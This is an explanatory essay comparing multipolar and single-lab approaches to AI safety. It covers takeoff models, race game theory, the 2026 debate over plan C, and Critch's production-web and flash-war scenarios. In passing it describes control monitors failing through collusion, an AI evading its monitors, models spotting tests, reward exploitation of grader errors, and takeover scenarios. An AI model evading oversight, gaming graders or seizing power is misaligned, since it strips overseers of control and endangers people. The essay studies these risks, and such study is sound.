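# Multipolar and interdisciplinary approaches to AI safety, and how they differ from alignment work inside a single lab

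## Unipolar and multipolar scenarios, and what alignment work in one lab covers

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most technical work in the field concerns alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developer intended. A smaller body of work starts from the fact that there are many developers, some of them in rival states, and that their systems increasingly interact. Researchers who take this approach use tools from economics, political science and the study of governance to examine what happens when several actors of comparable power compete, trade and bargain.

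This approach is usually called multipolar, a term from international relations, where scholars call a world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on whether it has one, two or more centres of power. Writers on AI mostly distinguish only between one and more than one. In a unipolar scenario, one developer, state or AI system gains enough of a lead to control the outcome. In a multipolar scenario, several actors or AI systems have comparable power and none can control the rest.

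### Singletons and decisive advantages

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave a chapter to multipolar scenarios. *Superintelligence 17*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his definition as a situation where no single agent takes over the world. This could happen by itself, or people could aim for it in the hope of greater safety. It is harder to analyse than a scenario with a single winner, whose actions may be predictable from its goals and abilities alone. With several powers, one also has to know how they will respond to each other.

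Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used "singleton" for the unipolar case, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. It could even be a universal moral code, provided that its followers favour one another and that monitoring works well enough to make joining worthwhile for the holdouts. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, but they also concentrate risk. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its neighbours can overtake it and its people can leave, but neither remedy exists under a bad singleton.

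A binding agreement among equals would turn a multipolar world into a singleton without anybody having pulled ahead. Bostrom (2017), in an article on openness in AI development, separated whether a singleton forms from whether a small group captures the future. Someone can oppose capture by a small group and still want a singleton, because many people's wishes could shape it together.

In a unipolar scenario, a singleton arises through what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted from his book in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, 2017). A developer could hold such a lead and still decline to take over.

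### Developers, states and systems

Writers on polarity count different things. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligences in *The polarity problem*. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, AI researcher Andrew Critch counts superpowers equipped with AI. Participants in the debate about racing often count companies. These counts can easily differ. One lab can run a huge number of agents, so a world with a single dominant developer may still contain many AI systems. One state can host many labs, as the United States hosts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If a government merged its labs into a national project, the number of developers would fall but the number of states would not change.

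The number of labs matters most when someone proposes that AI systems keep each other in check, but it is a poor guide to the number of independent checks. Bostrom pointed out in the 2017 article that copies or slight variants of one design may all contain the same flaw. If a variety of AIs did help, a single developer might be better placed to supply it, because it could balance the systems' capabilities. Separate developers might build more varied systems, unless they all work from the same published code.

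The number of AIs also affects which methods of analysis are useful. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on what decides between unipolar and multipolar futures, distinguishes an oligopoly of a few AIs from a "fully diluted" world with an almost unlimited number of them. Game theory suits a few players who watch each other's moves. For very large populations, the essay turns to equilibrium models from economics and evolution, in which no single participant matters much.

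### Takeoff speed and the number of powers

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. For a long time people treated the speed of takeoff and the number of surviving powers as one question. Critch's essay separates them in a table that crosses slow and fast takeoffs with unipolar and multipolar ones, and tells stories of disaster for both slow and fast multipolar takeoffs.

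Why did a fast takeoff seem to imply a single winner? *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, reproduces the equation behind it:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the intelligence of a system, O is the effort and skill that go into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further improvements. Once the system does most of the improving itself, O rises with I. If O equals I and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If two projects grow at the same rate but one starts earlier, the ratio of the leader's intelligence to the other's is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. With a lead of six months and a doubling time of six months, the leader is twice as capable. With a doubling time of one week, the same lead amounts to 26 doublings, which makes the leader about 67 million times as capable.

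*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) lays out the rest of the argument, which follows from a gap of that size. The forerunner becomes superintelligent before anyone else, which gives it a decisive strategic advantage, and it makes its lead permanent by disabling the competing projects. Bostrom argued that the considerations that might lead a human organisation to hold back in that position would restrain an AI less. The paper accepts that a large enough advantage could produce a singleton, though not that it always would, and denies that such an advantage is certain to arise.

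There is good reason to doubt that step. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that it holds only if a self-improving system doubles its capability in much less time than the gap to its nearest competitor. Early writers assumed doubling times of seconds to hours because they expected a machine to think at the clock speed of its processor. According to the essay, training a successor now takes three to six months, which allows very few rounds of improvement in a close race. Returns may also diminish, which would flatten the exponential curve. *Superintelligence 6*, another part of the reading-group guide, records a related objection from the writer Kevin Kelly that faster thinking cannot speed up progress very much while slower processes hold it back.

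Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had made a similar distinction years earlier. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, by KatjaGrace (2014), he agreed that very fast changes in capability would bring a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. One estimate under discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Christiano noted that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

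One project could gain a decisive advantage even in a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, supposed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance of one project being able to gain such an advantage at 30% or more. In Kokotajlo's toy model, a project can lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which the usual objection says is impossible. Every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret discoveries is ahead of each rival, even though the others together discover far more. At those speeds, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth about 30 years of industrial-era progress, and Kokotajlo judged that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The argument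 relies on historical analogy and on projects keeping their discoveries secret. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* still finds a reasonable chance of this outcome, but notes that the lead could be shortened by spies, hacking, leaks, defections and the loss of income from not selling innovations.

The remaining combination is a fast takeoff that leaves several powers standing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how it could happen with a model that has four quantities, all of them lengths of time. TT is the length of takeoff, which they assume to be the same for both systems. LT is the lag before the second system starts its takeoff. AT is the time the first system needs to plan and execute an attack that would permanently disempower an undefended rival, and DT is the time the second needs to prepare a defence. The attack comes at TT + AT and the defence is ready at LT + TT + DT.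 One power remains if the attack comes first:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

The takeoff time (TT) is on both sides of the inequality and cancels, which leaves AT < LT + DT. However long takeoff lasts, there is a single winner if the attack time (AT) is shorter than the lag (LT) plus the defence time (DT). With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single winner is almost certain. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the probability falls to about 0.003.

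Takeoff speed cancels out only if both takeoffs last equally long. Speed can also affect the other terms, since a system that is more advanced when its takeoff ends will need less time to attack or defend. But the model shows that the lag and the balance between attack and defence are the things to measure.

| | One power wins | Several powers remain |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Kokotajlo: the leading project hoards discoveries until its lead is decisive | Critch: automation spreads gradually through competing companies |
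| **Fast takeoff** | Bostrom: the first system to improve itself outruns its rivals and disables them | Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein: rivals start close together and can defend themselves before an attack is ready |

### What a lab's alignment programme contains

In any of the four cells, somebody has to build systems that do what their designers intend. Bostrom called this the control problem in the 2017 article, and distinguished it from the political problem of how to get the people and institutions that AI empowers to use it for the common good. Single-lab alignment, in which one developer tries to make its own models pursue the goals intended for them, is work on the control problem.

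Its most common target is intent alignment, which Christiano defined in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) as the property of an AI that is trying to do what you want it to do. "You" refers to the system's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Intent alignment doesn't require competence. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano still counted an AI as aligned if it wrongly concluded that its principal wanted apples and set out to buy them. Nor does it require the principal's wishes to be good, so a system can be perfectly intent-aligned with someone whose plans are bad for everybody else.

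Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) is an example of such a programme. Members of the company's alignment team described open problems they thought important, and Anthropic grouped them, cautioning that the list was a "tasting menu" and not complete.

Much of this work is measurement. Capability tests saturate quickly and often fail to track real-world impact, while alignment tests mostly cover surface properties. The team asks, for instance, what would justify the wide release of a model that can take extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in the laboratory. Since good behaviour in a test may have more than one cause, researchers on other projects study how the model arrives at its outputs. In one project, they study when they can trust a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

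Another group of projects, called AI control, does not rely on alignment. Researchers look for safeguards that would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one. A typical design adds a monitor, another AI that screens everything the untrusted model reads and writes. The weakness of this design is that the monitor may fail most often when the model misbehaves, for example because the two systems collude.

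Scalable oversight concerns tasks too hard for people to grade reliably. Anthropic describes the problem using two reward signals, R and R*. Training actually uses R, such as the approval of human graders, while R* is what a faultless judge would give. A model that can predict the difference, R − R*, can score well by exploiting the graders' mistakes. One line of research therefore trains a strong model on a weaker model's judgements (GPT-4 under the oversight of GPT-2, in one experiment) and checks whether the strong model merely copies the weaker one's errors. The list also covers defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answers it would otherwise refuse) and ways to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge.

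Nearly all of this assumes one developer, one model under study, and a single chain of command from the company to the model. The developer can retrain the model, read its internal states, restrict where it runs or withdraw it. Competitors and foreign governments hardly appear, which is reasonable in a list of technical problems because no lab can run experiments on its rivals' incentives.

The one real exception comes at the end, under "Miscellaneous". The team writes that transformative AI will probably arrive as many interacting instances, possibly of different AIs, and that the group can fail through poor coordination even if every instance is aligned to human values. The team proposes governing the agents through restrictions on what they may do in which context, or incentives for "prosocial" behaviour, perhaps learned from observation. A company can impose such rules on its own agents,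 but there may be nobody who can impose them across rival companies or states.

### Two labs, careful or fast

A simple example from game theory shows why that gap matters. Suppose two labs are each about to release a powerful system. Each can be careful and spend, say, six more months on safety work, or be fast and skip it. The numbers below show how well each lab does, with Lab A's result first. Higher is better. In an equilibrium, neither lab can do better by changing only its own choice.

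Here is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Going fast gets Lab A 4 instead of 3 if Lab B is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if Lab B is fast. Lab A therefore does better by going fast whatever Lab B does. The same is true for Lab B, so the only equilibrium is for both to go fast and get 2 each. Both would prefer the outcome where both are careful and get 3 each, but they cannot reach it through good intentions, because each would gain by switching to fast.

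The problem is an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the person who chooses. A lab that switches from careful to fast raises its own payoff by 1 and lowers its rival's by 2, whatever the rival does. A fine of more than 1 for going fast would make careful the better choice in every case, but someone would need the power to impose it.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. It uses the same four numbers, with the 3s and 4s exchanged:

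| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Lab A fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A lab with a careful rival now does best by being careful, which gets it 4 instead of 3, while a lab with a fast rival still does best by being fast, which gets it 2 instead of 1. Both labs being careful and both being fast are therefore equilibria, and the labs can get stuck in the worse one even though neither has anything to gain by betraying the other.

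Which outcome results depends on what each lab expects the other to do. Let p be the probability that Lab A assigns to Lab B being careful. Being careful then earns Lab A an average of 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, while going fast earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Being careful earns more if p is above one half. Enough evidence that Lab B will be careful can therefore persuade Lab A to be careful without a fine, so verification can help a great deal here by itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, verification alone is not enough. The same calculation gives 1 + 2p for being careful and 2 + 2p for going fast, so going fast earns 1 more even if Lab A is certain that Lab B will be careful.

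As the number of rivals grows, it becomes harder for a lab to expect all of them to be careful. This matters if being careful is worthwhile only when every rival is careful too. If each rival independently has an 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all of them are falls from 80% with one rival to about 33% with five. Bostrom similarly argued that a larger pool of capable competitors is more likely to contain at least one team willing to proceed without adequate safeguards.

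Which game real developers play depends largely on what a rushed victory is worth. The payoffs look like the prisoner's dilemma if the winner of an unsafe race keeps the prize, but they move towards the stag hunt if an unsafe system is likely to ruin its own maker. Better alignment inside one lab can change these payoffs, for instance by making it easier to be careful. It does not by itself change whose interests the lab serves, so an AI that faithfully advises Lab A in a prisoner's dilemma will advise it to go fast.

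### How the two kinds of work differ

Critch compares the two perspectives to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body at different levels. The perspectives are compatible but suggest different remedies. Focusing on the agents leads to trying to give each of them a strong preference against human extinction, while focusing on the process leads to trying to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and show that new ways of interacting are more cooperative than the old. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary.

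Alignment work in a single lab and multipolar work differ more in their standards of evidence than in their aims. A lab can test the same model thousands of times, varying one condition at a time. Nobody can rerun the arrival of advanced AI with three competitors instead of two, so multipolar work has to rely on formal models, simulations and historical comparison. An assumption as small as which outcome has a payoff of 3 and which has a payoff of 4 can determine the result in advance.

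| | Alignment work in one lab | Multipolar work |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit of analysis** | A model, or the models that one developer runs | The relations among developers, states and AI systems |
| **Meaning of success** | The model tries to do what its principal wants, and safeguards hold if it does not | The combined result of everyone's choices is safe, and no actor gains by upsetting it |
| **Who can act** | The developer, alone | Governments, standard-setters and groups of developers, often only jointly |
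| **What counts as evidence** | Evaluations, experiments on models, readings of their internal states | Game theory, simulations of many agents, the history of arms races, markets and treaties |

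## The case for aligning the leading system first

A developer can start work on alignment without getting a rival or a foreign government to agree to anything. Advocates of aligning the leading lab's system first also have stronger arguments: they say that alignment decides the outcome if one system wins and is still necessary if none does, that aligned AI should help with the politics, and that an extra researcher gets more done on alignment than on coordination. In November 2026 the writer Scott Alexander defended a strategy built on similar ideas, which started a public argument about whether safety-minded labs should be racing at all.

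### If one system wins

If one system gains a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can stop it from pursuing its goals, so those goals determine what happens next. Other labs, voters and foreign governments get what they want only if the system, or whoever directs it, gives weight to their interests. A treaty might have helped earlier by stopping the race, but once one system has won, there are no rivals left for a treaty to bind. The outcome then depends on the goals the developer trained into the system. On this view, safety work on the winning system is worth far more than the same work on systems that lose.

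It is hard to know in advance which system will lead, so researchers who want to align it first have to guess the right lab or develop methods that any lab could adopt quickly. For this approach to work, the system's lead also has to be long enough to be decisive.

Aligning the leading system first would not settle whose goals it serves. In *Alignment to Evil*, the pseudonymous writer Tetraspace points out that a superintelligence could steer the world towards any narrow target, so an organisation that solves the rest of alignment gets to pick the target. If the organisation is not committed to the common good, it will pick whatever its own members think is a good idea, and everyone else will lose out. Someone who puts alignment first can reply that flawed human goals are still much better than the goals of a machine nobody understands. That may well be right, but a government that expects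 to lose out still has a reason to race, even if it is certain that its rival's AI will work exactly as intended.

### If nobody wins

Alignment matters in a multipolar world too, because each power needs its systems to do what it intends. Suppose two states agree that their AI agents will stay out of each other's power grids. If one state's agents break in against its orders, the agreement fails even if the state signed it sincerely. So people can work on alignment without knowing whether to expect one winner or several, which is the basis for the claim that the work is never wasted.

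Alignment research can also reduce the alignment tax, which is the extra time, money and computing power needed to build a safe system rather than an unsafe one that does the same job. A company might accept 1% more training time, but probably not three more years of testing. A low tax lets a careful lab build a safe system and still finish first if there is going to be one winner, and makes it more likely that every lab's system is safe if there are going to be several.

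In the prisoner's dilemma between two labs, going fast earned each lab 1 more than being careful, whatever the other did. Suppose better alignment methods add g to a careful lab's payoff. Both labs will then be careful if g is more than 1, but will still go fast if it is less than 1.

It also matters which labs have the methods. If only Lab A has them and g is more than 1, Lab A will be careful while Lab B still goes fast and gets 4. So "never wasted" is too strong. In a race like this, alignment research changes how labs behave only if it sufficiently reduces what they give up by being careful and the leading lab shares what it learns. Even if every lab aligned its systems, Critch would dispute that this was enough.

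### AI as negotiator and inspector

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three abilities that safe development needs: developing new levels of capability safely (safety progress), tracking and forecasting how dangerous a development is (risk evaluation), and holding development back when safety requires it (capability restraint). Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.

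People who put alignment first hope that progress on it will also help multipolar and interdisciplinary work. An AI that reliably does what people ask could search thousands of possible treaties for one that both sides would accept, watch data centres for forbidden training runs, or look for loopholes in a draft law. It could also help align its successor, so a small lead for careful developers might grow with each generation.

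In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the blogger Decker (2026) compares the likely threat to a cancer. An AI would evade the AIs monitoring it for long enough to cause a disaster, perhaps with biological weapons or by convincing governments that they are under nuclear attack. If Decker is right, safety depends heavily on having monitors that people can trust.

Intent alignment makes a system serve its principal, so it matters who the principal is. Beijing would see an AI inspector perfectly aligned with the US government as an American inspector. The two sides would need to build one together or find a way to check each other's, which makes the technical problem a diplomatic one again. Aligned systems would also help too late if they became capable of negotiating treaties only after they became capable enough to be dangerous.

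### Where one more researcher helps most

Someone who thinks alignment and coordination are both necessary still has to decide which to work on. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compared two stories of disaster, one by Critch that presents it mainly as a failure of coordination and another that presents it as a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought the stories were quite similar, and that fixing or greatly reducing either failure would leave neither story very plausible. Shah's best guess was that an extra technical researcher would achieve more on intent alignment, all else being equal, but Shah expected this difference to matter less than which topic the researcher found more interesting.

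Shah's view applied to technical research in 2021, so it offers little guidance for an economist or a diplomat, and the balance of effort can change. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated a similar choice in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* They noted that both options were receiving substantial money and effort and that the better one was not obvious. They exchanged and revised statements in private until both were ready to publish, and their positions moved much closer together in the process.

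*What just happened?* argues that choosing research this way makes people less rational. The future could go so many ways that it is easy to find one in which your favourite project makes a difference, and people tend to do so. The essay is especially critical of motivated reasoning inside AI companies. This is a reason to be suspicious when a lab's employees conclude that their current job is the most useful thing they could do. It doesn't show that Shah was wrong, and a policy researcher could fool themselves in the same way.

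### Plan C

Scott Alexander's post "Against SURA" is aimed at people who think employees of safety-minded AI companies should quit. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the definition, which requires safety-minded companies to stop even if they expect the race to go on without them, their employees to quit, including those who work on alignment, and safety-minded countries to ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries keep racing. Alexander objects that SURA comes with no plan for what to do if the race continues anyway.

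Alexander divides the alternatives into plan A, which covers all attempts to get a global pause, and plan C, everything else. In Mowshowitz's rough summary, Alexander argues that plan A is best and people should try it, but it probably won't happen, so plan C succeeds in a large share of the futures in which humanity survives. Plan C depends on having companies that take alignment seriously. If those companies stop and their most worried employees leave, they ruin plan C to improve the odds of plan A, and Alexander doubts the odds would even improve. Mowshowitz disagrees with much of the post but accepts that plan A may well fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point.

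Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises plan C in four steps:

1. Safety-minded companies race now and widen their lead over the others as much as they can.
2. When AI is about to become superintelligent in a really dangerous way, they agree on a pause among themselves (unless only one of them is left in front).
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

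Decker, who sides with Alexander, explains in economic terms how a lead gives a company time to reduce risk. The company can spend more on monitoring during training, or delay whenever a situation looks dangerous, but both are expensive. To afford them, it needs some market power and a lead over at least the trailing firms. If the leaders paused today, the others would catch up, and companies would take more risks. Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, though Decker promises that the views are independent of the company. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least the next three years, which makes it easier to recommend continuing development.

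Racing to build up a lead also brings the danger closer. Suppose a careful lab would reach the danger point in 24 months and its nearest careless rival in 27. The careful lab speeds up and gets there in 18 months, while the rival copies some of its advances and gets there in 24. The lead has doubled from three months to six, but the careless system arrives three months sooner. This is a good trade if three more months of studying a nearly dangerous model are worth more than three more months for everything else, including plan A. Real leads may also be shorter than three months.

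The lab then has to recognise when further development would become dangerous, and pause. If it pauses too early, it uses up its lead studying a model that may be too weak to show the problems that matter. If it pauses too late, it may already have built a dangerous system. Recognising success is just as hard, because a model that behaves well in every test might be aligned or might have detected that it was being tested. A lab with a competitor six weeks behind will be strongly tempted to believe the model is aligned. Once released, the aligned system also has to keep carelessly built systems in check or stay ahead of them, or they will soon overtake it.

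### What if everyone followed plan C?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to Alexander on 28 November 2026. Buterin thinks that plan C is hard to reconcile with either of two common views of where AI is going. One view is that AI is "only" as big as the industrial revolution, in which case it seems natural to share it with all of humanity rather than let a small group in one country decide who gets what. The other is that AI could destroy the world within three years, and it is hard to see why people who believe this are building it at full speed.

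The main objection is moral, and Buterin takes it from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, which argue that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. One of those essays distinguishes symmetric weapons such as violence, which works equally well for good and bad people, from asymmetric ones such as logical debate, which, under good conditions, favours whoever is right. Buterin considers plan C the exact opposite of these ideals.

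Plan C fails such a test because any lab can tell itself that it is the responsible one and must get ahead of the others. If they all do, the result is a race among labs that each intend to be careful later. Buterin accepts that the plan makes perfect sense to the people inside it, but suspects that most conflicts look that way to those involved, with both sides having good reason to think they are right. If so, forcing your own idea of justice on others is hard to distinguish from selfishness. For the same reason, he thinks plan C amounts in practice to the openly domineering case for American victory that some technology entrepreneurs make, even though the tone is very different.

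According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin warned that plan C could create mistrust among the safety-focused labs themselves. That would be a serious problem for the joint pause, because after years of trying to beat each other, the labs would have to trust each other to stop when winning mattered most. Buterin would prefer to spread defensive capacity and access to AI more widely, which is closer to the case for having many competing AIs.

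### Surrender or joining in

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that a mutual pause including governments was always the first choice, and a pause among the most safety-minded companies the second. If the companies fail to agree, Alexander does not think the next step should be to press the better side to surrender. By analogy, Alexander argues that although wars are evil, nobody should ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and that although a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons would be great, no country should give up all of its own while its enemies keep theirs.

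Pace thinks these are the wrong comparisons and offers two others. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens raises an army to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. If the government stops the cartels, should it reward the militia or arrest its members too? In the other, a company that works on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than those at a rival company that is already building one.

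The two sets of analogies differ on how dangerous the better side's own project is. Ukraine's army doesn't threaten to kill everyone, while the doomsday device does, whoever builds it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is s if the safety-minded lab gets to superintelligence first and c if a careless lab does. Let q be the chance that a careless lab still gets there if the safety-minded one quits, and assume that otherwise nobody does. If the safety-minded lab is sure to win by staying in, staying is safer when

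s < q × c

If s is 20% and c is 50%, staying is safer when q is above 40%, and many people would accept that it is. If s is 45% instead, q has to be above 90%. The threshold also depends on the lab's lead. If s is 20% but staying gives the lab only an even chance of winning, the overall risk of staying is the average of 20% and 50%, or 35%, and q has to be above 70%.

Much of the dispute is about these numbers. People who think alignment is almost hopeless under race conditions put s close to c, which makes plan C look pointless. People who think a public walkout would help bring about a global pause expect quitting to lower q. Mowshowitz finds the effects of quitting uncertain but expects reasonable versions of SURA to help on balance, even if there is no global pause and everyone has to fall back on plan C. The formula won't persuade anyone who thinks it is wrong, whatever the odds, to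 build something that might kill everyone.

This argument also assumes that quitting is permanent, which it doesn't have to be. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea, and says that Alexander admits this deep in his post. In the version Irving defends, a leading lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capability research. The lab defines the pause to fit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition, and moves people to alignment and product work instead of firing them. If no other lab follows, it resumes training.

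A lab could instead promise to pause if the others do, but Irving doubts that this is easier to ask for. The lab would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond, which companies tend not to do. Plan C has the same weakness, because its pause also depends on companies correctly reading an unclear situation and then trusting each other.

Whether a trial pause is worthwhile depends on whether the labs are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a visible pause gives rivals a much better reason to be careful than a promise would, and they may follow. In a prisoner's dilemma, rivals would use the time to catch up, and the lab would resume training a few months later with a smaller lead.

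## The case that aligned systems can still add up to disaster

The case for first aligning the leading system depends on the assumption that an aligned system is mostly safe. Some researchers doubt this, even if every developer succeeds at alignment. If enough AI agents each serve their own principal at other people's expense, all the principals can end up worse off, even though every agent follows its instructions.

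### Ten faithful agents

Suppose ten AI agents each work for a different principal. Each agent can take an action, such as pumping more water from a shared reservoir, that gives its own principal 3 units of benefit but takes 0.5 units from each of the ten principals. If only one agent acts, its principal gains 2.5 units overall, and the other nine lose 4.5 in total, which is the externality.

Acting adds 2.5 to a principal's result whatever the other agents do, so all ten agents act. Each principal gains 3 but loses 5, 0.5 from each of the ten actions, and ends at minus 2. If no agent had acted, every principal would have ended at zero.

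No principal can fix this alone by giving better instructions. If one principal told its agent to hold back while the other nine carried on, its payoff would fall from −2 to −4.5. The problem is also easy to miss early on. When n agents act, each of their principals gets 3 − 0.5n, so they gain when up to five agents act, break even at six, and are worse off than at the start once a seventh joins in.

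A partial agreement helps a little. If seven agents hold back and three carry on, the seven principals lose 1.5 each instead of 2, while the other three gain 1.5 each. But each of the seven would rather be outside the agreement, and if one leaves, the remaining six lose 2 each again.

An agent that gave equal weight to all ten principals would not take the action, because its total harm to them is 5 and its benefit is only 3. But a principal who chose such an agent would do worse than one who chose an agent loyal to its owner.

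### Processes that outlast their participants

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes among many agents that tend to play out the same way whichever agents carry out the steps. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person gets distracted, the rest keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because people change places along the way, and whoever is in front chooses the route.

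Critch suspects that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not stop the process behind some of AI's dangers, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete. Similarly, when a group is heading to a restaurant, it may be easier to persuade everyone to go elsewhere than to stop one member from going.

A robust process probably has a control loop, a mechanism that pushes it back on course after a disturbance, as a thermostat does for room temperature. In Critch's main example, the loop is competition. A company that keeps slow human managers loses business to automated competitors until it either automates or shrinks. Either way, automated companies end up with a larger share of production. Someone who has identified the loop can predict this shift without knowing which company will automate first.

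Critch therefore treats prevention as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested choices lead to good results. The same kind of process can also protect people. For example, Critch supports Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal to use market-like competition to find regulatory solutions, so that regulation can keep up with the technology.

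### The production web

Critch illustrates this with a story about a "production web". AI researchers publish a method that combines language processing with planning, and competing companies use it to build software that helps managers run a business. The software turns out to do almost all of the managers' work, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster and trade more and more with one another across materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until together they can operate with no outside input. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.

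At first, people have little to complain about. Goods are so cheap that it is hard to bring a case against the companies, because antitrust law judges them by consumer welfare. Banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave regulators without a paper trail. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. As the companies keep producing, they gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

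Critch then retells the story with different agents taking the steps:

| Version | What AI takes over first | How banks and governments fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| **1a** | Management | Companies abandon the banks for digital currencies |
| **1b** | Software engineering | As in 1a |
| **1c** | Management | Banks automate too. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and the others relax theirs or decline |
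| **1d** | Bargaining between companies | Everything happens within months, and governments are slow to oppose something that looks beneficial |

In every version of the story, the pressure to produce more, and faster, is the same, and humans lose control. Protecting managers' jobs would only move the story from 1a towards 1b, and modernising the banks would turn it into 1c.

Version 1d happens quickly. A fictional company releases free software for building decentralised autonomous organisations, which are businesses run by code. After 150 days, these organisations have deals with almost every major company. They give away houses and food, and publish news that makes people think well of them. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories, each of which produces five more factories a day. The three are very good at making deals with each other, and to avoid conflict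 they agree to divide the planet among themselves, without including humans in the agreement.

All four versions assume that much of the economy quickly adopts whatever is most efficient. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi, who thought the essay one of the most important on the subject, found this assumption unconvincing. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to what they are getting. Both would slow the process and give governments longer to react. Kokotajlo had a more basic objection, because he thought that the biggest dangers do come from agents with bad goals and that the essay distracts from them.

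### Flash wars and structural risk

Critch's other main story is a "flash war". Two countries each build an AI system to monitor the other's weapons and retaliate with full force if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Adding human operators doesn't help if they have public orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack.

Better sensors would make the accidental malfunction less likely, but it leads to war because both countries rely on threats, distrust each other and have no way to de-escalate. Critch connects this to what Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe call structural risk, danger that comes from the situation actors are in relative to each other rather than from one actor's error or malice. If two states have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real, wiser leaders may not help much.

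In the discussion under the essay, one participant suggested how loyal AIs could start such a war. Each side's AI tries to help but is bad at military bargaining. It recommends a hair-trigger threat, explains it openly and convinces its principals that this is the safest policy. The example is fair because intent alignment doesn't require competence. The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that leaders would completely and irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems this incompetent. An AI powerful enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons should also be good at forecasting the risk of a catastrophe.

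### Christiano's objection

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano asked at what point an aligned company in the production web would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests. Such a company would also automate, trade with the others and produce as efficiently as it could. But its shareholders don't want to suffocate, he argued, so if oxygen were running out, an aligned AI should put as much effort into securing it as other machines put into securing electricity. Long before then, it should have explained to the board where things were heading. Christiano concluded that stories like this one require a failure of intent alignment.

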